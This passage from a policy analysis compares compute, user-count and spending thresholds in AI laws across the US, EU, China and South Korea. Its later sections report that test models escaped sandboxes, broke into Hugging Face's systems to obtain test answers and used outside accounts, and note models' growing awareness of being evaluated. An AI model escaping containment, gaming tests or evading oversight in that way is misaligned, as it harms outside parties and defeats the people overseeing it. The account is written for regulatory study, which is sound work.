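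The disclosure is consistent with compute still mattering. If a developer trains two models by the same methods, the one with more compute should still be better, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But he also says that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. When models are trained by different methods, ranking them by compute no longer ranks them by capability.

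Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how fast methods improve. This is difficult because most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Their statistical method links tests through the models that took more than one of them, and places every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. They could then compare how much compute equally capable models needed in different years. They estimated that the requirement falls about sixfold a year, so matching a model that took 10^26 operations requires, t years later,

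10^26 ÷ 6^t

The law review article cites an older and slower estimate, in which better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months.

| Years later | Compute needed at sixfold a year | Compute needed at a doubling every nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

The 10^26 figure dates from President Biden's order of October 2023. If the sixfold rate has held since then, a developer in October 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations using less than half a percent of the compute. A new model at the threshold would be as capable as one that took 2 × 10^28 operations with 2023 methods. The capability represented by the fixed number in the law has therefore risen every year, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the two estimates differ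 by a factor of nearly 14 after three years. Both estimates are averages, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

Efficiency gains also spread. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an early critique from Hyperdimensional, points out that start-ups, universities and Chinese companies under American export controls have the most reason to save compute, and that researchers publish many of their improvements freely.

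Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that large developers use the same improvements. If they reach each new capability first, everyone else has time to study it and prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer with ten times a rival's compute is about 15 months ahead, assuming both use the same methods. But this argument supports watching whoever uses the most compute at the time much more than it supports a fixed threshold.

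### Training that is hard to count

Reinforcement learning counts towards the total under the American state laws, but it can add far more capability per operation than the main training run. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, Kaplan's article shows how much by comparing each model's loss before reinforcement learning with its score on an index that combines many benchmarks.

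| OpenAI model | Loss after the main training run | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet were also almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140.

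Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. The change came in about April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after the main training run. He adds that the main run has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so its compute could become a better guide than it was in those years.

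Compute used in reinforcement learning is also hard to count. The model first generates many attempts at a task, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. It then learns from some of them, which takes about six. A model with 100 billion parameters that generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a fifth of them uses 2 × 10^24 operations for generation and 1.2 × 10^24 for learning. The total is 3.2 × 10^24 if generating the attempts counts as training and 1.2 × 10^24 if it doesn't. If a second model grades the attempts, the total also depends on whether its operations count.

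Synthetic data, meaning text that one model writes to train another, raises the same problem on a larger scale. A model with a trillion parameters that writes 5 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 10^25 operations, which equals the EU's systemic-risk threshold before the new model's training begins. According to the law review article, the EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data toward the total. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. Even under the EU approach, a developer that trains five models on the same synthetic text needs to know whether to add the 10^25 operations to each model's total or divide them among the five.

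A small model can also learn from a large one's answers, a method called distillation. Suppose a company spends 2 × 10^26 operations training a large model and then 10^25 training a small one to imitate it. The small model may acquire much of the large one's ability, but its own compute count is only a twentieth as high. Adding the large model's training compute to the small one's total would fix this but create a worse problem, because even a weak model distilled from a frontier model with little compute would then count as a frontier model. A company that learned from a competitor's model also might not know how much compute to add.

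SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new model if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, and as a derivative of the original if it used less. This rule would have settled who was responsible for a modified model, but it relied on the number of operations to judge how much the model had changed. The Claude Sonnet and OpenAI scores suggest that this is unreliable.

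### Compute spent when a model runs

A model also uses compute each time it works on a task, and additional compute often improves the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this effect by giving the same models larger and larger token budgets. A model can use a larger budget to work longer on one attempt, checking and correcting itself, or to make several separate attempts.

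AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the largest effects in cybersecurity. The institute estimated how long each task would take a skilled person, then found the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best current models, that length rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. On one simulated network attack, which would take an expert around 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

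The gains were smaller but still clear in other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%, and performance on mathematical and academic questions improved by a similar amount with budgets of up to 5 million. On a medical benchmark, extra tokens soon stopped helping. According to AISI, more compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. This is a problem for regulators because cyberattacks are among the harms that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

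Using more tokens on a task does not change a model's training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens takes roughly 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^7 = 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of a 10^26-operation training run. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the attempt costs $500. A model can therefore become more dangerous after release, with no further training, because users spend more on each task or because tokens become cheaper.

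Training still determines how well a model uses a large token budget, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. A weak model won't become good at hacking just because it is given 50 million tokens. But a regulator can't predict much about the size of the gain from the amount of training compute, because newer models also benefit from better methods.

### From capability to harm

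High capability is close to a necessary condition for many of the largest harms, because weak models can't carry out or explain a complicated attack. It is not a sufficient condition, and some harms depend on specialised rather than general capability. Biden's order therefore set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such a model may be useless for most tasks and still help someone design a pathogen.

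Risk also depends on how a model behaves. IT之家 reports scores from Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer doesn't intend. Larger models did somewhat better, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of being evaluated, which makes the trend harder to interpret. Even if the improvement is real, it may not reduce the risk. If a larger model misbehaves half as often but causes ten times as much damage each time, the expected harm is five times greater.

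Incidents are a more direct test than either argument. In November 2026, California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends changes to the state's AI laws. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

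SB 53, the law in force, was a poor way to learn about such events, mainly because it defined an incident too narrowly. A model can escape and break into another company's systems without triggering the duty to report if nobody is hurt, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains. The new report recommends that companies disclose any loss of control, whether or not it injures anyone, and that the deadline for most reports be cut from 15 days to two, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

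Lowering the compute threshold would not have closed that gap, but the threshold creates another, because SB 53's reporting duty covers only frontier models. Developers would not have to report an escape by a model below 10^26 even if someone died, and Kaplan's disclosure means that some very capable models are below that figure. The state's summary of its recommendations does not mention the 10^26 figure, but it proposes baseline standards for "all AI companies". If the legislature took that phrase literally, the figure would matter much less. Wiblin describes the same standards as applying to large frontier companies, in which case who has to meet them would still depend on the definition of a frontier model.

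California could learn more about compute and risk by asking for the model's training compute in every incident report. After a few years, the state could compare the rates of serious incidents for models above and below 10^26 operations. That comparison would be better evidence than anyone had when the threshold was set.

### Checking the figure and affording the compute

Developers can estimate the compute for the main training run in advance, but the compute for reinforcement learning is harder to predict because they may continue for as long as the model keeps improving. They will still know the total before release.

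An auditor with access to the company's records can check the total from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × maximum speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their maximum speed that chips reach in practice. Suppose 30,000 chips run for 96 days, each with a maximum speed of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40%. The total is about 10^26 operations. If utilisation was actually 30%, the total is 7.5 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. This precision matters only for models near the threshold, but an auditor needs the company's logs to calculate the total that precisely.

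Kaplan says that outsiders without such access have typically overestimated the compute used to train Claude models, so a regulator relying on public estimates could have classified some models wrongly.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how an audit might work. Each company would keep a database recording the chip-hours and purpose of every job its chips run. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive the auditors. That error would be small enough for almost any threshold case. However, their plan measures a company's total use of compute, because its purpose is to verify a slowdown in AI research. To apply a threshold, the auditor would also have to assign each job to a particular model, including jobs that generate data for several models.

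California's report recommends similar accounting. According to Wiblin, companies would tell the state every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could cap the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Measuring the compute used to train a single model would not reveal that share.

Checking becomes harder as the compute needed for a given capability falls. The training run in the example uses 30,000 chips for a total of about 69 million chip-hours. After two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains, an equally capable model would need only 1.9 million chip-hours, which 1,000 chips could provide in 80 days. backslashN argues that many proposed international agreements depend on monitoring large clusters of chips, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train a dangerous model, if they aren't already.

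The same arithmetic affects who can afford to train such a model. At $2 per chip-hour, the original run costs about $139 million, which excludes universities and nearly all start-ups. Two years later, the equivalent run costs less than $4 million. *California SB 53* (2025) addresses this problem in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

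A fixed threshold can also cover many more models as spending grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. The number of developers would be much smaller, because one company can release several models a year. So far, the claim that compute thresholds exempt small developers has held up well. The more serious problem is that they can also exempt frontier models.

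### Compute against the seven criteria

| Criterion | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Tracks the harm | Partly: more compute helps if methods are equal, but methods change quickly |
| Measurable in time | Yes, before release, though reinforcement learning can push a model over the line late |
| Verifiable | Yes with the company's records, poorly without them |
| Hard to game | Partly: some ways of improving a model add few counted operations |
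| Tolerable errors | Yes for harmless models above the line if the duty is light; doubtful for dangerous models below it |
| Stated reason | Partly: the EU meant its figure to capture the most advanced models, which anyone can check against current ones |
| Revisable | Depends on the law: by decree in South Korea, by a new statute in California |

Training compute, like bank assets, is easy to measure but less reliable for identifying the cases that matter. It is therefore a reasonable trigger for a notification requirement but a poor way to establish that a model is safe.

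Heim and Koessler's plan relies on closer tests to correct the filter's mistakes, but those tests can correct only the mistake of including harmless models. Suppose developers release 100 models in a year, ten of them dangerous, and a compute threshold covers 20 models, including six of the dangerous ones. Good tests can clear the 14 harmless models at modest cost, but they won't catch the four dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test those. The European Commission can still designate such a model if it learns of it, but in California, New York and Illinois the model stays outside the frontier duties until the legislature changes the law.

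## Scale of deployment as a measure of risk

A compute threshold misses a model that was trained with little compute, even if millions of people use it. A threshold based on the number of users would catch that model, and Bommasani and colleagues list this measure alongside compute as an example of what an AI threshold can use. But the number of users is only one of several things people mean by deployment.

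### What counts as deployment

| Meaning | What someone would count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users | Accounts | A person who signed up once and never came back counts as much as a daily user |
| Active users | People who used the service in a given day or month | Someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who talks to a chatbot for hours |
| Business customers | Companies with an account | A bank with ten million customers and a one-person design firm each count as one |
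| Volume of use | Requests or tokens processed | A harmless translation job can use more tokens than a cyberattack |
| Use in critical systems | Hospitals, power grids or banks that rely on the model | A national grid operator is a single customer |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and automated systems | The model may have no outside users at all |

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote does not, because otherwise nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. To make this measure usable for regulators, the study proposes counting the people who send a model more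 than a set number of requests in a set period, such as a month, but it leaves the number of requests open.

Counting users is easy for a company that runs its own chatbot. It is harder when other companies build on the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model. Suppose a developer's chatbot has three million monthly users, and two other companies run apps on the same model with four million and two million. The developer's records would list three million people and two business customers, although the model has about nine million users. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose that every company offering a model to users report its own count, if it serves enough people, and that the regulator add up the reports. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to make little difference. Because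 user numbers go up and down, a company would have to keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below the threshold.

Counting people also hides large differences in volume. A million people who each use 10,000 tokens a day use 10 billion tokens. One firm running 1,000 automated agents, each using 10 million tokens a day, uses the same amount but counts as a single customer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU's compute threshold and the one in President Biden's order attach no duty to computing done after training. A provider could report total volume from its billing records, but it would have to look at customers' requests to find out what they were using the tokens for. Ansari notes that this affects privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run.

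Röttger and colleagues leave use in critical systems out of their proposal. A law can cover such use by listing the relevant applications, without counting users. South Korea does this with a "high-impact AI" category, which covers fields such as health care and energy. Companies in that category must prepare risk-management plans, human oversight and safeguards for users, according to the International Trade Administration.

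### Harm that grows with exposure

The argument for a user threshold rests on a simple product:

expected harm = users × chance of harm per user × severity

If two services are equally risky for each person, the one with more users does more harm.

Röttger and colleagues apply this reasoning mainly to bias. A chatbot that slants its answers about politics may hardly affect any one person, but the effect on public opinion could be considerable if tens of millions of people use it. This could happen even if the model isn't advanced and nobody misuses it. Röttger and colleagues think such harms are almost certainly happening already. But they concede that "reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so a user count can be a good measure of the risk from bias but a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

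Two invented cases show how poor it can be. Suppose that every case of serious harm is a death:

| | Public chatbot | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 50 |
| Yearly chance of harm | 1 in a million for each user | 1 in 10,000 for the whole project |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | 1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |

A threshold of 45 million users, or even 10,000, would cover a mass-market chatbot but miss a research model used by 50 researchers. A threshold low enough to include the research model would also cover almost every AI product on the market.

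Suppose that a safety duty costs $1 million a year and prevents a tenth of the expected deaths, and that society values preventing a death at $10 million. In both cases the duty prevents $100 million of harm, a hundred times its cost. For chatbots as risky as this one, the benefit is proportional to the number of users and equals the cost at one million users, so the cut-off belongs there. For the research model, the benefit hardly depends on the number of users. If half the researchers stopped using it, the chance of an accident might be much the same.

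A regulator can also learn more from experience with the chatbot than with the research model. If the chatbot's risk stays constant, it will cause roughly 80 to 120 deaths in most years, so investigators can look for a pattern and the company can fix the product. The research model would have a 99% chance of causing no deaths over a century, so even a clean record that long would be almost no evidence that the project was safe.

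Deliberate misuse is different again. If one user in a million would try to carry out a serious attack with a model's help, the chance that n users include at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 10^-6)^n

If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of being an attacker, the chance that a service has at least one is about 10% with 100,000 users, 63% with one million and 99% with five million. More users still means more attackers, but if one attacker can do most of the damage, most of the risk is present long before a service reaches 45 million users. A user threshold for that risk would have to be so low that requiring safeguards before release would make more sense.

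### The EU: business customers and ChatGPT

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users. Read literally, this threshold counts customers who can use the model, whether or not they do. A cloud company with 10,000 business customers could therefore take a model past the threshold in a day by adding it to its catalogue. The Act gives no figure for end-users.

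Since the 10,000 figure doesn't designate a model by itself, the Commission can ignore a misleading count. It is less clear that the duties suit the problem. Röttger and colleagues looked at a 2025 draft of the code of practice, which spells out what providers of systemic-risk models should do. The draft singled out four risks, all from advanced capabilities, and treated discrimination and harm to democracy as secondary. One of the duties, protecting a model's parameters from theft, does nothing about a popular chatbot with a political slant. Röttger and colleagues think most of the others, such as documenting risks and ways to reduce them, are general enough to help.

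The Digital Services Act applies a user threshold to whole services. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Act, which made it the first AI chatbot to face the rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. The 45 million line, a tenth of the EU's population, was never meant for AI in particular. OpenAI publishes figures for ChatGPT's search features, and they have grown quickly:

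| Period | Average monthly users in the EU |
|---|---|
| To October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The two earliest figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* and the latest from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

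By the end of September 2025, the average was already 2.7 times the threshold. The designation came eleven months later, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so the extra duties will start about 15 months after that date. Part of the delay probably came from deciding how to classify ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. A chatbot that never searched the web might fall outside the category however many people used it.

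Averaging adds a further delay. A service that grew steadily from zero to 90 million users over six months would average only 45 million for that period.

A user threshold fits these duties well. OpenAI has to assess and reduce the risks that ChatGPT creates for minors, users' mental health and elections, among other things, and all of these risks depend on how many people use it. Applying the threshold to the service also keeps the duties in force when OpenAI puts a new model into ChatGPT, because the service keeps its users. The model starts with none but could reach much of that audience within days, so a threshold based on a model's past use would take effect too late for the widest releases.

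### China and South Korea

China has a much lower user threshold for a narrower group of services. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes rules for AI that imitates a person's character and way of talking to offer continuing emotional contact, such as a virtual partner. The rules exclude customer-service bots, work assistants and study tools. Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and that it took effect on 15 July.

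A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial authorities before launch, after a major technical change, and on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The law firm Han Kun (2026) gives the same figures. A service reaches the registered-user threshold first only if fewer than a tenth of its registered users are active in a given month. For example, an app with a million accounts and 50,000 monthly active users meets only the registered-user threshold.

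A hundred thousand people is about 0.007% of China's population, while the EU's line is 10% of its population. The gap is easier to defend than it looks, because people may talk to a companion chatbot for hours a day and come to depend on it. The harm per user could therefore be much greater than on a shopping site. Under the formula for harm that grows with size, a duty that prevents ten times as much harm per user should start at a tenth as many users.

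The Chinese rules also use the threshold sensibly, as a second check on a service that the provider has already assessed. The assessment has to cover how long people use the service, how old they are and how it responds to users in crisis, much of which a provider can only guess at before launch. The fines are small for a large company, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

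South Korea uses its threshold of one million daily users only to decide which foreign companies need a local representative. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, a foreign company also needs one if its revenue reaches one trillion won (about $662 million) in total, or 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) from AI services. All three tests use figures from the previous year, and the user test averages only the last three months of that year. A foreign start-up that launched in January and had five million daily users by March would therefore not need a representative until the following year. That delay does little harm when the duty is to appoint a contact person, but it would be much harder to accept if the duty were safety testing.

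### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, and the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards for it. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

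OpenAI had not given the models direct internet access, but they got out of the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI's team also noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI later found that the models had used four accounts on other services during the incident.

OpenAI shut down the prototype and tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow research. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account of events, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, reports that the company also paused some of its work on frontier models. On 22 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models for such behaviour during training and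 testing, even when the damage falls short of the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The prototype had no public users and was never going to have any, so no user threshold could have covered it. GPT-5.6 Sol's user count was also irrelevant, because the harm came from a test, not customer use. The incident shows that a model can harm outsiders before anyone outside the company has used it, though one incident with limited damage can't show how often this happens.

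Laws differ in how far they cover models that companies use internally. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in SpringLex's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Ansari cites legal research by Pistillo which finds that the Act does apply to AI systems that companies use internally, with narrow exceptions, but adds that nobody has worked out in detail how the duties would apply to their daily operation. Latham & Watkins expect internal use and research to fall outside the Chinese rules, because the provider isn't offering the service to the public. SB 53 goes further and already requires large developers to assess the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use, according to Diario TI.

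The number of employees would be a poor measure of the risk from a company's internal use of AI, because fifty engineers might direct 10,000 agents that can edit the company's code and use its computers. Measuring how much work the agents do without supervision and which systems they can reach would be more informative.

### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own machines, and nobody can count the model's users. One downloaded copy may run on a server with five million users, while an automated system may download the same files a thousand times for a single team. Röttger and colleagues reject downloads, "likes" and press mentions as substitutes for a user count, because none of them shows how many people use a model in a given month or whether those people are in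 the EU.

Röttger and colleagues' reporting system would capture part of the use of open models, since companies that host these models know how many customers they have. It leaves out people who run a model only for themselves, on the reasoning that they would add little to a total in the millions. That is fair if the concern is bias, but someone could use a single private copy to carry out an attack.

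Adding up the hosts' reports could also impose duties on the developer of an open model because of customers it has never dealt with, on services it doesn't control. By then the developer could do little to help, because it cannot recall the copies, whereas the provider of a closed model can correct it for everyone at once or withdraw it. Ansari adds that users can remove safeguards built into an open model by training it further, though controls on the platforms that host it may survive. Any duty meant to prevent serious misuse of an open model therefore has to apply before publication, when the model has no users.

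### The duties a user threshold suits

| Criterion | Deployment scale |
|---|---|
| Tracks the harm | Yes for small harms spread over many people; no for disasters that need only one user, or none |
| Measurable in time | Yes for continuing duties; no for anything due before release |
| Verifiable | Partly: providers have the records, but outsiders can't reconstruct them, and private copies of open models leave none |
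| Hard to game | Partly: a provider could divide its users among several versions of a model |
| Tolerable errors | Yes for protecting users, if basic duties apply from launch; no for security and containment |
| Stated reason | Weak: the EU's 45 million is a share of the population and not a level of harm |
| Revisable | Yes in the EU, where the Commission can update its figures without a new statute |

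Some ways of staying under a user threshold are harmless. A company that stops accepting customers at 99,000 to avoid a Chinese safety assessment also limits the number of people it can hurt. But a company that divides 90 million users among three nearly identical versions of a model lowers the count for each version without reducing the number of people it could harm. A regulator can prevent this by counting the users of the whole service, as the Digital Services Act does.

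A user threshold suits duties that deal with the effects of ordinary use, such as studying whether people become dependent on a chatbot, auditing it for bias, giving researchers access to data, or keeping a representative in the country. These duties cost a small provider a lot per customer, and most of them produce better information once many people are using the product. A user threshold would come too late for testing whether a model can help someone make weapons, protecting its parameters, and securing test environments, because these measures have to be in place before the product has any customers.

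A legislature that uses both compute and number of users also has to decide how to combine them. If a duty applies only above both thresholds, the research model with 50 users is exempt however much compute went into training it. If the duty applies above either threshold, the developer of a simple chatbot with 50 million users has to pay for weapons tests that the chatbot would almost certainly pass. It is better to give each duty its own trigger, basing user protections on the number of users and containment requirements on something the regulator can measure before release.

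## Company revenue and spending as a trigger

Before a model is released, a regulator can also measure its developer by revenue or research spending. California, New York and Illinois already reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further and argue that the main trigger should be the developer's size rather than the properties of any one model, an approach they call entity-based regulation.

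### Why regulate the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue mainly that much of the danger comes from how a company works. A developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it. The developer might also hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal check meant to prevent such things. Rules about how a developer handles its models would not cover any of these cases.

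Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. A team of several hundred small models raises a similar problem, since each may fall far below a compute threshold.

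The break-in at Hugging Face, a year after the paper came out, supports this argument. The models' hacking ability mattered, but better test procedures at OpenAI could have prevented the harm without any change to the models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks. American law regulates medicines mostly product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory rarely makes that pill more dangerous. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so the law regulates the bank. They think AI resembles banking because a developer keeps changing its models and the systems around them.

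A rule for companies also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune, combine and update models all the time, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to specify which changes count. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found and, between reports, disclose major decisions likely to increase the risk. Someone would still have to decide what "major" means, but that is a judgment about risk.

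Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal covers both the trigger and the duties, and a law can adopt one without the other. For example, SB 53's duty to assess risks from internal use regulates company practice but still depends on a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such hybrids as a sensible intermediate step.

### Whether spending is a steadier measure

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a threshold would need updating much less often than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

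This is plausible for the leading companies. When training becomes more efficient, a developer's next model may fall below 10^26 operations, as most of Anthropic's 2026 models did, but the company usually spends the savings on more research, so a spending threshold would continue to cover it. But the threshold can become outdated as budgets grow. If research budgets double every year, a company that spends $125 million today will reach $1 billion in three years, and the rule will then cover developers that nobody had in mind when it was written.

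Spending is also harder to define than it looks. Suppose a company buys $2.4 billion of chips that last four years, and uses them a third of the time for research and the rest to serve customers. Counting the whole purchase gives $2.4 billion in the first year. Counting only the research share gives $800 million, and spreading that share over the life of the chips gives $200 million a year. Only the first method puts the company above a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for depending on technical definitions. A spending threshold needs such definitions too, though accountants have more experience with defining spending.

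A company might also split its research among several subsidiaries to avoid the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long dealt with such tactics, for example by treating banks under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier.

### Ability to pay and amount of risk

A legislature may exempt small companies because they can't afford to comply or because they pose less risk. These two reasons can justify different thresholds.

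Companies with more revenue can more easily afford to comply. A duty that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million, but half the revenue of one that earns $10 million. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, gave a similar reason for supporting the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that uses research spending as a trigger. In a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office, he said the approach avoids one-size-fits-all mandates and focuses on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

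But a company's revenue is not part of the F ÷ B rule, which compares the cost of a duty with the harm it prevents. If an audit costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of harm on average, it is worth having even if the developer earns only $20 million. Affordability matters if the audit would put the developer out of business, because F should then include society's loss of whatever the developer would have produced. Even then, the government could pay for the audit instead of waiving it.

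Revenue is a rough guide to risk. It tends to rise with the number of customers, so it has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a user count. A large conglomerate may earn most of its revenue from advertising or phones rather than AI. A revenue threshold can also take effect late. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer that launches its first product in February 2027 and earns $3 billion by December would not count as large until January 2028.

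Research spending is a better guide than revenue to whether a company can afford oversight and how much AI development it does. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can afford a $10 million audit even if it has no customers. Its research budget also covers reinforcement learning, synthetic data and failed experiments, which a count of one model's training compute may leave out. Still, spending is an imperfect measure of what a company can build, because a company can waste a huge budget or copy published methods for little money.

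Ball and Ramakrishnan take seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will become cheap, in which case a spending threshold would miss many of the developers that have them. They argue that the leading companies would still need separate rules, because the most advanced models would create additional risks. They admit they have no very good answer for everyone else, but they put more weight on protecting critical infrastructure than on strict controls over who may possess a powerful model, because such controls would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation.

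### The figures in laws and bills

California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million before passing the bill. The change affects developers with revenue between the two figures that can train a model above 10^26 operations. At the prices assumed earlier, one such run costs more than $100 million, so most of these developers would rely on investors' money and could be growing fast.

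Utah's HB 286 used similar figures. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill died in the state Senate after the Trump administration said it was "categorically opposed".

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) also began with revenue. Their June 2026 discussion draft covered companies that had trained a frontier model and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. Seven weeks later they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which relies mainly on spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) describes three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those below it.

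Anthropic published a framework in June 2026. As Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover developers that build very large models and meet either a revenue test or a spending test.

| Law or proposal | Condition on the model | Condition on the company | Duties for companies that meet both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | None | More than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research | Left open |
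| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, on top of the basic reports |
| Anthropic's framework | Very large | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Testing, safety plans, incident reports, outside review |
| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10^26 operations | None | Report on each new model, incident reports |
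| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

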